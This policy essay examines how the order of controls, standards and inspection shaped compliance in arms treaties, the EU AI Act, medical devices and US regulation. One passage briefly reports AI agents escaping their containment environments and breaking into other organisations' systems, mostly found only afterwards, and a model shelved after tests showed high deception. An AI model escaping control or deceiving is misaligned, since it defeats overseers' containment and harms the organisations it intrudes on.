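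The convention had a standing promise to ban the weapons, but nothing in it made members worse off for resisting inspection. A country that had honestly given up its weapons could see the protocol as mostly a burden on its drug companies and defence laboratories. The Soviet deception should have been the strongest argument for inspection, but it also persuaded some sceptics that a state able to hide a programme of that size could hide one from inspectors.

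Waiting for verification might not have produced a better result. Without the convention, the Soviet Union would presumably have run much the same programme, but without having to lie about complying with a ban. The countries that did comply might have kept the option of developing the weapons.

### Inspectors from the start

Around 1970, diplomats began to treat chemical weapons separately from biological ones. More armies had chemical weapons and valued them, so governments wanted a ban they could check. Negotiations on that ban lasted until 1992. In the 1980s, Iraq repeatedly used chemical weapons against Iran and its own Kurdish population, although it belonged to the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned their use in war. In 1985, while the new treaty was still being negotiated, exporting countries formed the Australia Group to coordinate export controls on chemicals that Iraq had been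 buying for weapons. The group began as a stopgap but still meets today, long after the treaty was completed.

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993. It would take effect 180 days after the 65th country ratified it, but no sooner than two years after it opened. The convention took effect in April 1997. By then a commission in The Hague had hired and trained inspectors and written their procedures, so inspections could start within weeks.

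The delay also left a gap in national law. In March 1995 a Japanese cult released sarin, a nerve agent it had made itself, on the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people. Making sarin was not a crime in Japan at the time. The convention requires members to outlaw it, but Japan had not yet ratified the convention, which was not yet in force anywhere.

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had to destroy their main class of chemical weapons in four stages, each with a deadline. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons and the United States nearly 28,000.

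| Deadline | Share destroyed by then | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2000 | 1% | On time | 2003 |
| April 2002 | 20% | On time | 2007 |
| April 2004 | 45% | 2007 | 2009 |
| April 2007 | All | 2023 | 2017 |

Burning or neutralising nerve agents safely turned out to be slow and expensive. Russia needed foreign money to build its plants, and the US Congress made the army look for alternatives to incineration at two sites after residents objected. The convention allowed members to extend the final deadline by up to five years, to April 2012. Russia and the United States both took the full extension and still missed the new deadline.

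By then the United States had destroyed about 90% of its stock and Russia over 60%. Other members could have declared both countries in violation. Instead, in December 2011, members voted 101 to 1, with Iran against, to let both countries finish on schedules they would publish, with regular progress reports and visits. Members could be lenient because inspectors were at the destruction plants while they operated and could see that the weapons were being destroyed. Leniency would have been harder to justify if nobody could tell whether a country was slow or was keeping its arsenal.

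The convention also tied trade to membership. From the start, members could not trade the most dangerous chemicals with non-members. In April 2000 the ban was extended to a second group, which includes some chemicals with commercial uses, so countries that stayed out had three years before they lost access to members' trade in these. To sell a third, more widely used group to non-members, exporters need only a certificate from the buyer's government about how the chemicals will be used.

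These limits helped win Senate approval for the convention. The main association of US chemical companies told senators that staying out could cost its members up to $600 million a year in exports, and the Senate approved the convention five days before it took effect. Political deals with reluctant senators also mattered. Still, this is the clearest case in this group of an external control that pushed a country towards a standard, and exporters knew that their government had to join for the limits to be lifted.

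Inspectors have been much better at monitoring declared chemical weapons than at finding hidden ones. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, but the convention's investigators later concluded that Syrian forces had carried out chemical attacks in 2017 and 2018. Russia finished destroying its declared weapons in September 2017. Less than six months later, someone used a Soviet-designed nerve agent against a former Russian spy in Britain. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory, but none did so in the convention's first 25 years.

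### Telling weapons from civilian technology

Vaynman and Volpe try to explain why states can inspect some technologies and not others. They ask how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors need to see more if the uses look alike, and what they see is likely to reveal other secrets if the technology is widely used.

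| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970. Few technical obstacles to a treaty | Warships and aircraft. States rely on their own intelligence or on limited inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology. States need intrusive inspections and can accept them | Cyber weapons and satellites since 1970. A "dead zone" where most treaties fail |

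They tested this on 24 weapon technologies, splitting some into periods because the technology changed. In 1964 Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. The United States insisted on inspecting both, and talks on a freeze failed. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in underground silos and the space rockets on large open launch pads, so the Americans could drop the demand and agree on limits.

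The theory is less helpful in explaining why the chemical and biological weapons treaties differ. Vaynman and Volpe give both kinds of weapon the same scores since the 1950s, rating them as hard to tell from civilian products, with few military uses and many civilian ones. Yet the chemical treaty has an intrusive inspection system and the biological treaty has none. One likely reason is that a chemical arsenal useful to an army runs to thousands of tonnes, while a laboratory can grow a dangerous amount of bacteria from a small sample. Chemical companies also helped design inspections that protected their trade secrets, and the Cold War was ending as the chemical talks finished.

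Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone. They argue that military and civilian systems will look alike from outside, and that states will refuse to show how their systems work because armed forces and companies will use them for many other purposes. They suggest that governments regulate what states do with AI, since others can observe the effects, though this means acting only after the damage is done.

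Their forecast applies less well to chips. They left microprocessors out of their study because a chip is a component, not a weapon, and their comments on AI are about military systems. Daley places large AI data centres somewhere between missile silos and biology. A data centre is easy to find because it is big and uses a lot of power, but the same chips may serve a shopping site and an intelligence agency on the same day.

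Harack, Trager and colleagues are more hopeful than Vaynman and Volpe. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), they think states could verify rules about computing in data centres within a few years, given a serious effort, even if developers learn to spread training across many sites. This would require new monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides trust. They share Vaynman and Volpe's pessimism about AI in weapons, so the disagreement is mostly about which kind of AI a treaty would cover.

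The nuclear comparison applies best to chips. Few companies make them, inspectors can count them, and the lesson of Iraq applies directly, because counting declared chips would not reveal an undeclared data centre. The comparison is weaker on secrecy. A nuclear inspector sees little beyond the nuclear industry, while an inspector who monitors a data centre may learn about a country's companies, spies and armed forces. Daley adds that a government must worry about what a rival's future AI systems could work out from inspection records collected today. Better analysis therefore makes inspection more dangerous to accept, even though it also makes cheating easier to detect.

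States could reduce that problem by keeping military and commercial computing in separate buildings, as happened with rockets. Inspectors could then visit the commercial buildings and learn less about military work. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI data centres away from sensitive sites for much the same reason. Separation would not establish what happens in the military buildings.

Model weights are closer to biological agents, since they are easy to copy and hide and have many harmless uses. A treaty that banned certain models without limiting the chips that train and run them would be in roughly the same position as the Biological Weapons Convention. The dated stages of the Chemical Weapons Convention suit steps that inspectors can count, such as registering chips or shutting down a share of them. They are much less suited to a requirement to make models safe, because nobody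 can measure when a country has completed 45% of that work. The convention's limits on trade with non-members could work for chips as long as a few countries control the supply.

### The gaps side by side

| Case | What came first | Length of gap | What happened in it | How it closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Neither ban nor inspection | No gap, but a delay of three years before the first Soviet test | Both countries built bombs | It didn't |
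| Non-Proliferation Treaty, model agreement | Ban | 13 months | IAEA committee wrote the rules | Planned negotiation |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, export rule | Duty to control exports | 4½ years to the first list | India's nuclear test | Planned list, then stricter guidelines after the test |
| North Korea | Ban | 6 years 4 months | It separated plutonium | It accepted inspectors after the US announced weapons withdrawals |
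| Undeclared nuclear sites | Ban, with checks on declared material | 27 years | Iraq's hidden programme | Additional Protocol, for states that accept it |
| Biological weapons | Ban | Over 51 years | Secret Soviet programme | Still open |
| Chemical exports | Export controls | 12 years | Iraq's chemical attacks continued | Convention took effect, and the controls stayed |
| Chemical weapons | Ban and inspection together | None at the start, after a four-year wait | Sarin attack in Tokyo during the wait | Not needed, though destruction ended 16 years late |
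| Comprehensive test ban | Monitoring | About 30 years since the treaty opened | North Korea tested six bombs, and the stations detected them | Still open |

These cases are not a random sample. They are famous, often because something went wrong, and few historians study gaps that passed without incident. The cases also exclude cheating that nobody discovered, which probably makes treaties with weak inspection look more effective than they were. Vaynman and Volpe avoid part of this problem by covering every weapon technology they could identify, but they compare technologies and do not test the order of steps.

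The rows also overlap. North Korea and Iraq each appear twice, and the United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of the rules, so the nine rows provide much less evidence than nine independent cases would. Two gaps that closed as planned, the model agreement and the first export list, had a named body already working on the missing part. The biological convention had no such body for its first two decades. That is a plausible explanation, but a government willing to set up such a body may already want the gap closed.

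## Controls that waited for standards

In May 2023, before the EU's AI Act became law, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write technical standards for high-risk AI. The act entered into force in August 2024, and most of its duties for high-risk AI were to begin in August 2026. In July 2026, CEN and CENELEC published the first of the standards, and lawmakers postponed the duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

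These duties work as an external control, because a company can't lawfully sell a high-risk system in the EU without meeting them. Lawmakers delayed the control to allow time for the standards to be developed, much as people who favour standards first would advise. The EU did the same with medical devices over a longer period. In the United States, AI companies have mostly had voluntary standards with no external control to enforce them.

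### How a company shows that it complies

The act treats two main groups of AI systems as high-risk. The first is systems for sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, grading students or controlling borders. The second is AI that serves a safety function in products such as lifts and toys. Providers of both must manage risks, check their training data, keep records and let humans oversee the systems. The systems must also have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the act does not give a figure.

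A harmonised standard turns such duties into instructions that an engineer can follow:

1. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for a standard.
2. A committee of experts writes a draft, and national standards bodies and others comment on it in a public enquiry.
3. The national bodies normally hold a formal vote, and CEN and CENELEC publish the result.
4. The Commission checks the standard against the act and, if satisfied, lists it in the EU's Official Journal.
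5. Authorities then presume that a company following the standard meets the duties it covers.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the last two steps, which give the standard its legal value. A company may ignore the standard and show compliance another way, but it then has to persuade the authorities that its method is good enough.

Missing standards cause a bigger problem for some biometric systems, because their providers can assess their own systems only if they follow harmonised standards. Otherwise they must go to a notified body, an outside organisation that a government has approved to certify products. If no notified body has been approved for these systems yet, providers cannot lawfully sell new ones, however safe they are, which is a strong reason to delay the duty.

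### Why the standards were late

Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, blames the delay on the complexity of the work, a tight timetable and the limited resources of the standards organisations. The committee is also one of the largest and most diverse in European standards work, and it has to reach consensus. It had no international standard to borrow from for some of the act's requirements. The Commission had asked for the standards more than a year before lawmakers finished the act, so the committee began with requirements that could still change.

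The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC also missed a later deadline that autumn, according to IAPP's *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems*. The Commission then missed its own deadline for explaining which systems count as high-risk. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, asked policymakers to give companies "the same breathing room they have afforded themselves".

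Companies meanwhile had to prepare using draft standards. For *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 European organisations, including the AI lab Mistral and the defence company Helsing, about how they were dealing with the unfinished standards.

In October 2025 the standards organisations adopted emergency measures to finish by the end of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a small group of experts would complete six of the most delayed drafts. A standard that did well in the public enquiry could skip the formal vote, and the committee would address any comments in the next version. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. Companies might have to follow a standard with known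 faults and then adapt to a corrected one.

These measures came ten months before the duties were due to start and a month before the Commission proposed to delay them. The approaching date therefore seems to have made the standards organisations hurry. This is some evidence against the idea that a control must wait for its standard, but it doesn't show that the organisations could have finished in time.

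The first standard to appear, EN 18286, covers quality management, meaning the procedures a company uses to control its own work. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as part of a broader suite, so companies still need other standards for other duties. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* lists it as in force from 14 October 2026. Even after publication, the standard creates a legal presumption of conformity only if the Commission lists it.

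### The readiness trigger that lawmakers removed

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (November 2025) proposed amendments that would have replaced the fixed start date with one set by the Commission's confirmation that enough support was available. Duties for sensitive uses would have begun six months after that confirmation, and duties for AI in products 12 months after it. Without confirmation, the duties would have begun on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

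The law that passed kept those final dates and dropped the trigger.

| When the Commission confirms readiness | Start for sensitive uses | Start for AI in products |
|---|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | End of June 2027 | End of December 2027 |
| End of March 2027 | End of September 2027 | End of March 2028 |
| End of September 2027, or never | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| No confirmation needed (the law as adopted) | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

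The Commission's proposal would have started the duties five months earlier for sensitive uses and seven months earlier for products if the standards had arrived on schedule at the end of 2026 and the Commission had confirmed readiness at once. Lawmakers gave up that chance for fixed dates that companies could plan around. PPC Land's *EU AI Act gets its first real haircut* (2026) reports that a joint committee of the European Parliament rejected the trigger by 101 votes to 9 because it would create unacceptable uncertainty. The Council, which represents the member states, also wanted a fixed timeline, according to SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI*.

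Their objection is reasonable, because a company would have had to prepare for the earliest possible date without knowing whether it would apply. But the final dates limited both that uncertainty and what anyone could gain by stalling, which is the usual weakness of a readiness trigger. A less obvious weakness was that the Commission could count its own guidelines as support, so it would have judged whether its late work was good enough.

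The adopted version has the opposite risk, since the duties will start in December 2027 even if the standards are late again. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the Commission believes the new sequence will help ensure standards are in place first. Under the law, the Commission should have support ready "in due time", but some of it will arrive close to the start. For example, it has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on how providers should monitor systems after sale, three months before the first duties begin.

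Companies also had little warning of the change. The final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun. Any company that had spent money to be ready in August had done so to meet a deadline that no longer applied.

### What happens during the delay

The delay has a lasting effect because the act mostly exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin. A company that launches a job-applicant screening program in November 2027 can keep selling it in 2028 without meeting the duties, unless it significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities lose this exemption in August 2030.

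If companies launched a hypothetical 50 new high-risk systems a month for sensitive uses, the 16-month delay would exempt 800 more systems. Many exemptions may not last, because developers update software often. But the rule gives companies a reason to launch before the deadline and then avoid major improvements, including some that would make their systems safer.

Nobody has published a good estimate of the harm. The Commission predicted its whole package would save €297 million to €433 million, but it did no impact assessment, arguing the changes were technical and left no policy options worth comparing. Laws on data protection, discrimination and product safety still apply, so the gap is only partial. An applicant rejected by a biased program can still complain, but may find it harder to prove her case without the records the act would require.

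Lawmakers used the delay to strengthen verification. They gave the Commission's AI Office powers to inspect, impose fines and make companies' promises binding when a system is built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group. In its proposal, the Commission estimated that its new tasks would need the equivalent of 53 full-time staff, 15 of whom it could find internally.

Under certain conditions, they also let notified bodies that already certify products assess high-risk AI in those products from 27 July 2026 until January 2028. That permission ends about six months before the duties for AI in products begin. The bodies can apply for full approval at any time, but if many wait, manufacturers could face a shortage of approved bodies just as they start to need certificates.

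The same law created one new control without waiting for a standard. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider whose system could foreseeably produce such material must have "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Lawmakers gave examples, such as filters and training a model to refuse, but left providers and authorities to decide what is adequate. They accepted that uncertainty for a harm they thought was serious and easy to recognise.

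### General-purpose models and the code of practice

The EU took a different approach to general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began. All developers must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. Those with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

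No harmonised standard existed for these duties either. The Commission appointed independent experts to write a code of practice that developers could sign and follow in the meantime. They began in September 2024 and published it in July 2025, two months late but three weeks before the duties took effect. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The AI Office said it would not treat signatories as having broken their commitments if they needed the first year to carry them out fully.

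The code took less than ten months, while the first harmonised standard for high-risk AI appeared 38 months after the Commission's request. The experts had an easier job in some ways, because they were writing for few developers and could settle the wording themselves after consulting hundreds of participants, without a consensus among national bodies. The code also has less legal force than a harmonised standard. Developers can rely on it to show how they meet their duties, but it does not give them a presumption of conformity, as the European Parliament and Council noted in the 2026 law.

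Lawmakers left these duties unchanged when they delayed the ones for high-risk systems, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026). The interim arrangement therefore served its basic purpose, since the duties began on time and most leading developers had agreed on how to meet them. It is harder to tell whether their models became safer, because the companies that signed already had their own safety policies.

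A single code would probably have worked less well for high-risk AI, because thousands of providers make it for uses ranging from exam software to lift controls. But lawmakers could have delayed only the duties that needed a detailed standard. A company can keep logs and register its system before experts agree on how to measure accuracy, so inspectors would have had some records to examine from August 2026.

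### Medical devices

The EU's medical device rules show the effects of a longer series of delays. A French company, PIP, had filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years while a German notified body certified its quality system. Partly in response to the scandal, the EU adopted stricter rules in 2017. Manufacturers needed better clinical evidence, and most existing devices needed new certificates. Notified bodies also had to requalify under tougher conditions before they could issue those certificates.

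Manufacturers therefore depended on certifiers who were not ready. The first notified body qualified in January 2019, and only 20 had qualified when the medical device regulation began to apply in May 2021. The Commission did not list the first five harmonised standards under the regulation until two months later, in July 2021.

| Date of change | What lawmakers delayed | Old deadline | New deadline |
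|---|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | Certificates for some low-risk devices that had not needed them before | May 2020 | May 2024 |
| April 2020 | Start of the medical device regulation, because of the pandemic | May 2020 | May 2021 |
| January 2022 | Full compliance for most existing diagnostic tests | May 2022 | May 2025 to May 2027, depending on risk |
| March 2023 | New certificates for existing medical devices | May 2024 | December 2027 or December 2028, depending on risk |
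| June 2024 | Full compliance for existing diagnostic tests, again | May 2025 to May 2027 | December 2027 to December 2029, depending on risk |

The Commission surveyed notified bodies in October 2022, 19 months before the old certificates were due to run out. They had received 8,120 applications and issued 1,990 new certificates, while nearly 23,000 old ones had yet to expire. The bodies expected to have issued about 7,000 by the deadline, less than a third of the number expiring. The two kinds of certificate don't match one for one, but that doesn't explain such a large shortfall.

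MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, found in a 2022 survey that more than 85% of devices with old certificates still lacked new ones. Over half of the responding companies planned to drop some products. The association has an interest in such results, and companies often drop old products anyway. But doctors also worried about losing specialised devices, such as heart catheters for newborn babies, that sell too few units to justify the cost of a new certificate.

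Lawmakers would have been unwise to enforce the 2024 deadline. Hospitals could have lost useful equipment, and notified bodies with thousands of files to clear might have approved devices after checking little more than the paperwork. That kind of approval had already failed badly in the PIP breast implant scandal.

Waiting did produce more certifiers, with the number of notified bodies under the regulation rising from 20 in May 2021 to about 50 in 2025. But until the new deadlines, many patients will receive devices approved under rules the EU had decided were too weak. Some of those devices can stay on sale until the end of 2028, more than 11 years after lawmakers adopted the replacement rules. Each extension also gave manufacturers reason to expect another.

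In 2023 lawmakers tried to counter that expectation by attaching conditions to the extension. A manufacturer got the extra time only if it applied to a notified body by May 2024 and signed an agreement with one by September 2024. This made the extension a linked step, in which a company had to make progress to keep selling its existing device. The AI law has no similar condition for high-risk systems, so a provider that has done nothing gets the same 16 months as one that is nearly ready.

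The device rules also included a readiness trigger with no final date. Manufacturers did not have to register devices in a new public database until the Commission had declared it ready, which lawmakers had expected in 2020. The Commission declared the first parts ready in November 2025, and companies had to start using them six months later. The six-year delay helps explain why a final date matters so much in a readiness trigger.

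### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic had made the best-known promise in the United States to wait for safeguards. From 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause developing more capable models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. The company set the threshold, tested its own models against it and would have imposed the pause itself.

Anthropic removed that pledge in February 2026. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It also said that the tests often gave unclear results and that a single company might not be able to achieve the strongest safeguards alone. Under the new policy, it publishes safety goals and regular reports on risk, but it no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

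This is what we would expect from the argument about one-sided restraint. The pressure to drop a rule is greatest when the rule is about to require a sacrifice. Anthropic had hoped its policy would lead other companies and governments to adopt similar rules. Several companies did publish safety policies, but none of those policies could make Anthropic confident that everyone would stop together.

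Anthropic later delayed a model's training to improve safeguards, so the removal doesn't show that the company stopped caring about them. But outsiders can no longer check Anthropic's conduct against a promise, so a future delay depends more on its managers' judgment at the time.

### The White House accord

The voluntary accord that Trump and six companies signed in September 2026 has four layers of checks: internal controls, an internal team to test them, an outside auditor and a board committee. Under the accord, the controls should cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems they were not supposed to enter.

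The audit requirement leaves the content of the audits open. It also does not say who counts as independent or what qualifications auditors need, according to National Law Review. Companies don't have to publish the results. Trump's June executive order at least gave agencies a deadline for setting a threshold, though they kept the resulting framework secret.

In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official examines the accord's wording. The official negotiated security agreements with companies for the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. The accord's signatories "believe" that companies "should" adopt the four layers. They use "will" only when they promise to meet regularly and develop standards.

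The accord's supporters have a reasonable case for starting this way. Sanger (2026) reports that David Sacks called it far better than waiting years for an international agreement that would probably never come. National Law Review adds that a duty to have effective controls and independent tests may age better than detailed technical rules. Auditors could learn what works inside the companies, and Congress could later write those lessons into law, as the accord suggests.

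But other people can learn from an audit only if they can see some of it. If each company hires its own auditor and keeps the report private, six audits could leave Congress with little to build on. The minimum internal standards the companies have promised would be more useful if the companies published them.

An earlier attempt gives reason for doubt. In July 2023, many of the same companies made similar promises to President Biden. Ben Buchanan, who helped write that agreement, told Sanger that officials knew voluntary pledges would not be enough, which is why Biden followed them with an executive order. Trump cancelled that order, so the pledges were never fully tested as a first step towards binding rules. Three years after making the pledges, the companies still had no common audit standard.

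In summer 2026, by the companies' accounts, AI agents escaped the environments meant to contain them and broke into other organisations' systems. Sanger writes that virtually all such cases came to light only afterwards. The companies had safety policies and early-warning systems, so having their own standards was not enough to contain the agents.

Companies have a better record of stopping models they knew to be unsafe. Sanger reports that OpenAI ended work on GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed high levels of deception. No law required the company to give up the product. Company standards seem to have worked better when managers had test results to act on than when they had to notice something unexpected during training or testing. Even under an outside rule, inspectors might have missed the same signs and failed to catch the agents.

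### State laws with later audits

Some US states are writing audits into law in stages. California has provided for a registry of AI auditors, and Illinois will require audits of frontier developers from 2028. A registry shows developers and officials which auditors are available, which helps build the capacity for verification before every developer needs it. It does not by itself settle what an auditor should test.

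The main weakness of the White House accord is that a company can skip the audit without breaking any law. The date in Illinois avoids this problem and gives auditors time to hire staff and agree on methods. Before that date, officials have to rely mainly on what developers disclose.

Illinois could have the same problem as the EU's medical device rules if too few qualified auditors exist in 2028. It will need far fewer audits, since only a few companies develop frontier models, but few people can judge those models and AI companies compete to hire them. The state could reduce the risk by adopting the EU's condition from 2023 and requiring each developer to sign an agreement with an auditor some months before the first audit is due.

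## How the order of steps affects compliance

A frontier developer in Illinois has to decide well before 2028 how much to spend preparing for its first audit. The developer will have wasted the money if legislators postpone the audits, if auditors would have missed the problems it fixed, or if auditors test something it did not prepare for. The order in which a government introduces controls, standards and verification changes how likely each of these is, and therefore how many companies prepare.

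### When preparing pays

Suppose preparing for a rule costs a company *k*. A company that does nothing expects to lose p × d × F, where *p* is the chance that the rule applies on time, *d* is the chance that someone detects a breach and *F* is the penalty. A company that prepares may still have guessed wrong about the final standard. If its preparation has a chance *q* of meeting that standard, its expected loss falls to p × d × (1 − q) × F. Preparing pays if the difference between the two losses is more than the cost:

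p × d × q × F > k

A firm date for the control raises *p*, verification raises *d*, and a finished standard raises *q*. The numbers below are invented and based on a penalty of 100 and a cost of 20.

| Situation | p | d | q | Expected saving | Does preparing pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm date and some inspection, unfinished standard | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 15 | No |
| Firm date, some inspection and finished standard | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 45 | Yes |
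| Some inspection and finished standard, doubtful date | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 18 | No |
| Firm date and perfect standard, little inspection | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | No |

Because the terms multiply, a government can't easily make up for a very low one by improving the others. If inspectors catch only a tenth of breaches, the saving is only half the cost, even with a certain date and a perfect standard. For the saving to exceed the cost, the penalty would have to exceed 200, and officials may hesitate to impose such a heavy penalty on the few companies they happen to catch.

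Putting controls first raises *p* but leaves *d* and *q* low. Putting standards and verification first raises *d* and *q*, but developers may doubt that a control with no start date will ever take effect.

Linked steps let a government start with the duties it has already defined. Suppose that, of the preparation cost of 20 in the table's top row, 4 is for keeping records and 16 is for new safety tests. The rules on records are clear (*q* is 0.9) and carry a penalty of 20, so preparing for them saves 9. The rules on tests are vague (*q* is 0.15) and carry a penalty of 80, so preparing for them saves only 6. Preparing for the whole package therefore costs more than it saves, but preparing for the rules on records alone is worthwhile.

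The inequality leaves out some reasons to comply. A hospital might refuse to buy an AI system from a developer with a poor safety reputation. If preparing wins business worth 10, the total gain in the top row rises to 25 and preparing becomes worthwhile. Some companies share a rule's aim and would comply anyway, as Anthropic's decision to delay a training run suggests.

Fear of falling behind a rival makes a state less likely to comply. If the state expects to lose 30 in military or commercial advantage by complying, its total loss from compliance is 50, so even a saving of 45 is not enough to make compliance worthwhile.

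The inequality also leaves out the option of preparing later. A company that can prepare later at little extra cost may wait even when preparing now would be worth the cost, because it will know more by then.

### How one postponement leads to another

Suppose 100 companies have preparation costs spread evenly between 0 and 50, and the government postpones the rule if fewer than 75 are ready. If the standard is finished and inspectors catch half of all breaches, a company prepares when its cost is below 45 × p.

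| Chance companies give the date (p) | Companies that prepare | Government's decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | Keeps the date |
| 0.7 | 63 | Postpones |
| 0.5 | 45 | Postpones again |

If companies trust the date, enough of them prepare that the government can keep it. If an earlier postponement has lowered that trust to 0.7, too few prepare, and officials can honestly cite low readiness as a reason to postpone again. In this example, companies' doubts prove correct whenever *p* is below about 0.83.

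A postponement can still raise readiness when the standard is unfinished. With *q* at 0.3, only 30 companies prepare even if they all trust the date. If the government waits until *q* reaches 0.9 and trust falls to 0.7, 63 prepare. Readiness improves as long as *p* × *q* rises. The EU could defend its delay for high-risk AI this way, because most of the standards were missing. If it delayed again after finishing them, it would lose trust without raising *q*.

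### Medical codes with a moving deadline

US health care provides an unusually clear example of falling trust in a deadline. In January 2009 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) told doctors, hospitals and insurers to switch by October 2013 to ICD-10, a more detailed set of codes for diagnoses and procedures. Providers knew which codes to prepare for, and insurers would reject claims that used the old ones, so the main doubt was about the date.

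In 2012 HHS moved the deadline to October 2014. HHS's *Administrative Simplification* (2012) cites a survey in which up to a quarter of providers thought they would miss the original deadline. In another survey, nearly half of 2,140 providers did not know when they would finish working out how the change would affect them. HHS expected the delay to save $3.6 billion to nearly $8 billion because unprepared providers would avoid manual claims and emergency loans. It expected the delay to cost $1 billion to $6.6 billion, mostly because organisations that had already started would pay 10% to 30% more. Neither estimate includes the delay's effect on providers' trust in the next deadline.

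The extra year produced little preparation at first. The Workgroup for Electronic Data Interchange (WEDI), a health technology group, surveyed 974 organisations in February 2013, and Health Data Management's *ICD-10 Readiness Survey Results* (2013) described the findings as "a disturbing lack of industry progress". Congress postponed the switch again in April 2014, and HHS set October 2015 as the new date. According to Health Data Management's *Final Rule Establishes New ICD-10 Compliance Date* (2014), HHS acknowledged that many organisations had already invested in meeting the old date but argued that the new one would help the less prepared.

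Health Data Management's *Survey Shows Providers Making Little ICD-10 Progress* (2014) reports that two-thirds of the providers WEDI surveyed had slowed their work or put it on hold by August 2014. About 60% had earlier planned to start testing by that summer, but only a third had begun, according to Becker's Hospital Review (2014). Fierce Healthcare reported that in a later WEDI survey of 1,174 organisations, more than half said possible further delays were the biggest obstacle to getting ready, which is about as close as a survey can come to measuring a low *p*.

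*ICD-10 and the Provider* (2014), a set of slides for the federal advisory committee NCVHS, presents a provider survey in which 47% of the answers were that preparation had continued after a delay and 24% were that momentum or credibility had been lost. The slides nonetheless call ICD-10 "the code that cried wolf". A provider with an extra year may also slow down without doubting the new date. WEDI's surveys drew between 514 and 1,174 responses, so some of the changes in their results may reflect who answered.

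In June 2015 nearly a quarter of physician practices told WEDI that they would miss the October deadline, and another quarter were unsure, according to Healthcare Innovation (2015). The government kept the date anyway. In the first weeks after the switch, Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, denied about 10% of claims, roughly its usual share.

Medicare had also promised that for a year it would not deny doctors' claims merely because a code was too general, provided the code came from the right family. This eased the penalty for honest mistakes without moving the deadline. The EU's AI Office gave a similar grace period to companies that signed its code of practice.

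### Power plants that waited for the courts

Two economic studies look at what companies did, rather than what they told a survey, when they doubted that a rule would apply.

In 2005 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced tighter limits on sulphur dioxide from coal plants in eastern states, to start in 2010. Florida, Minnesota and Texas argued in court that the rule should not cover them, so plants there had extra reason to doubt that it would. *Waiting on the Courts* (Dorsey, 2017) compared changes at plants in these states with changes at plants in the other states the rule covered.

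By 2009, generating units in the three states were 12 percentage points less likely than other units covered by the rule to have installed scrubbers, expensive equipment that removes sulphur from exhaust gas. The other covered units had cut their emissions before the rule took effect, but those in the three states had cut theirs by little more than units the rule never covered. Some plants seem to have bought cleaner coal instead, which they could stop buying if the rule was overturned, but the evidence for this is weaker.

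In December 2008 the court exempted Minnesota but not Florida or Texas. Scrubbers take one to two years to install, and in 2010 units in Florida and Texas were more likely to add them than units elsewhere. Dorsey estimates that the delay cost plants in Florida and Texas $333 million in extra pollution permits. Minnesota's plants saved $81 million on equipment they turned out not to need, so the net cost was $252 million.

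Doubt had less effect on plants whose regulators let them recover costs from customers, perhaps because those plants could pass on *k*. Plants in the three states had responded to an earlier sulphur rule much as plants elsewhere had, which supports Dorsey's comparison. But limiting the comparison to states with similar political conditions removed three-quarters of the sample, and the effect was similar in size but no longer statistically significant.

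A record of reversing rules can also lower *p*. Fabrizio (2012), as described by Dorsey, found that state renewable energy mandates raised investment significantly less in states with a history of reversing regulation. Abandoning the AI Diffusion Rule may have similarly reduced trust in US chip controls.

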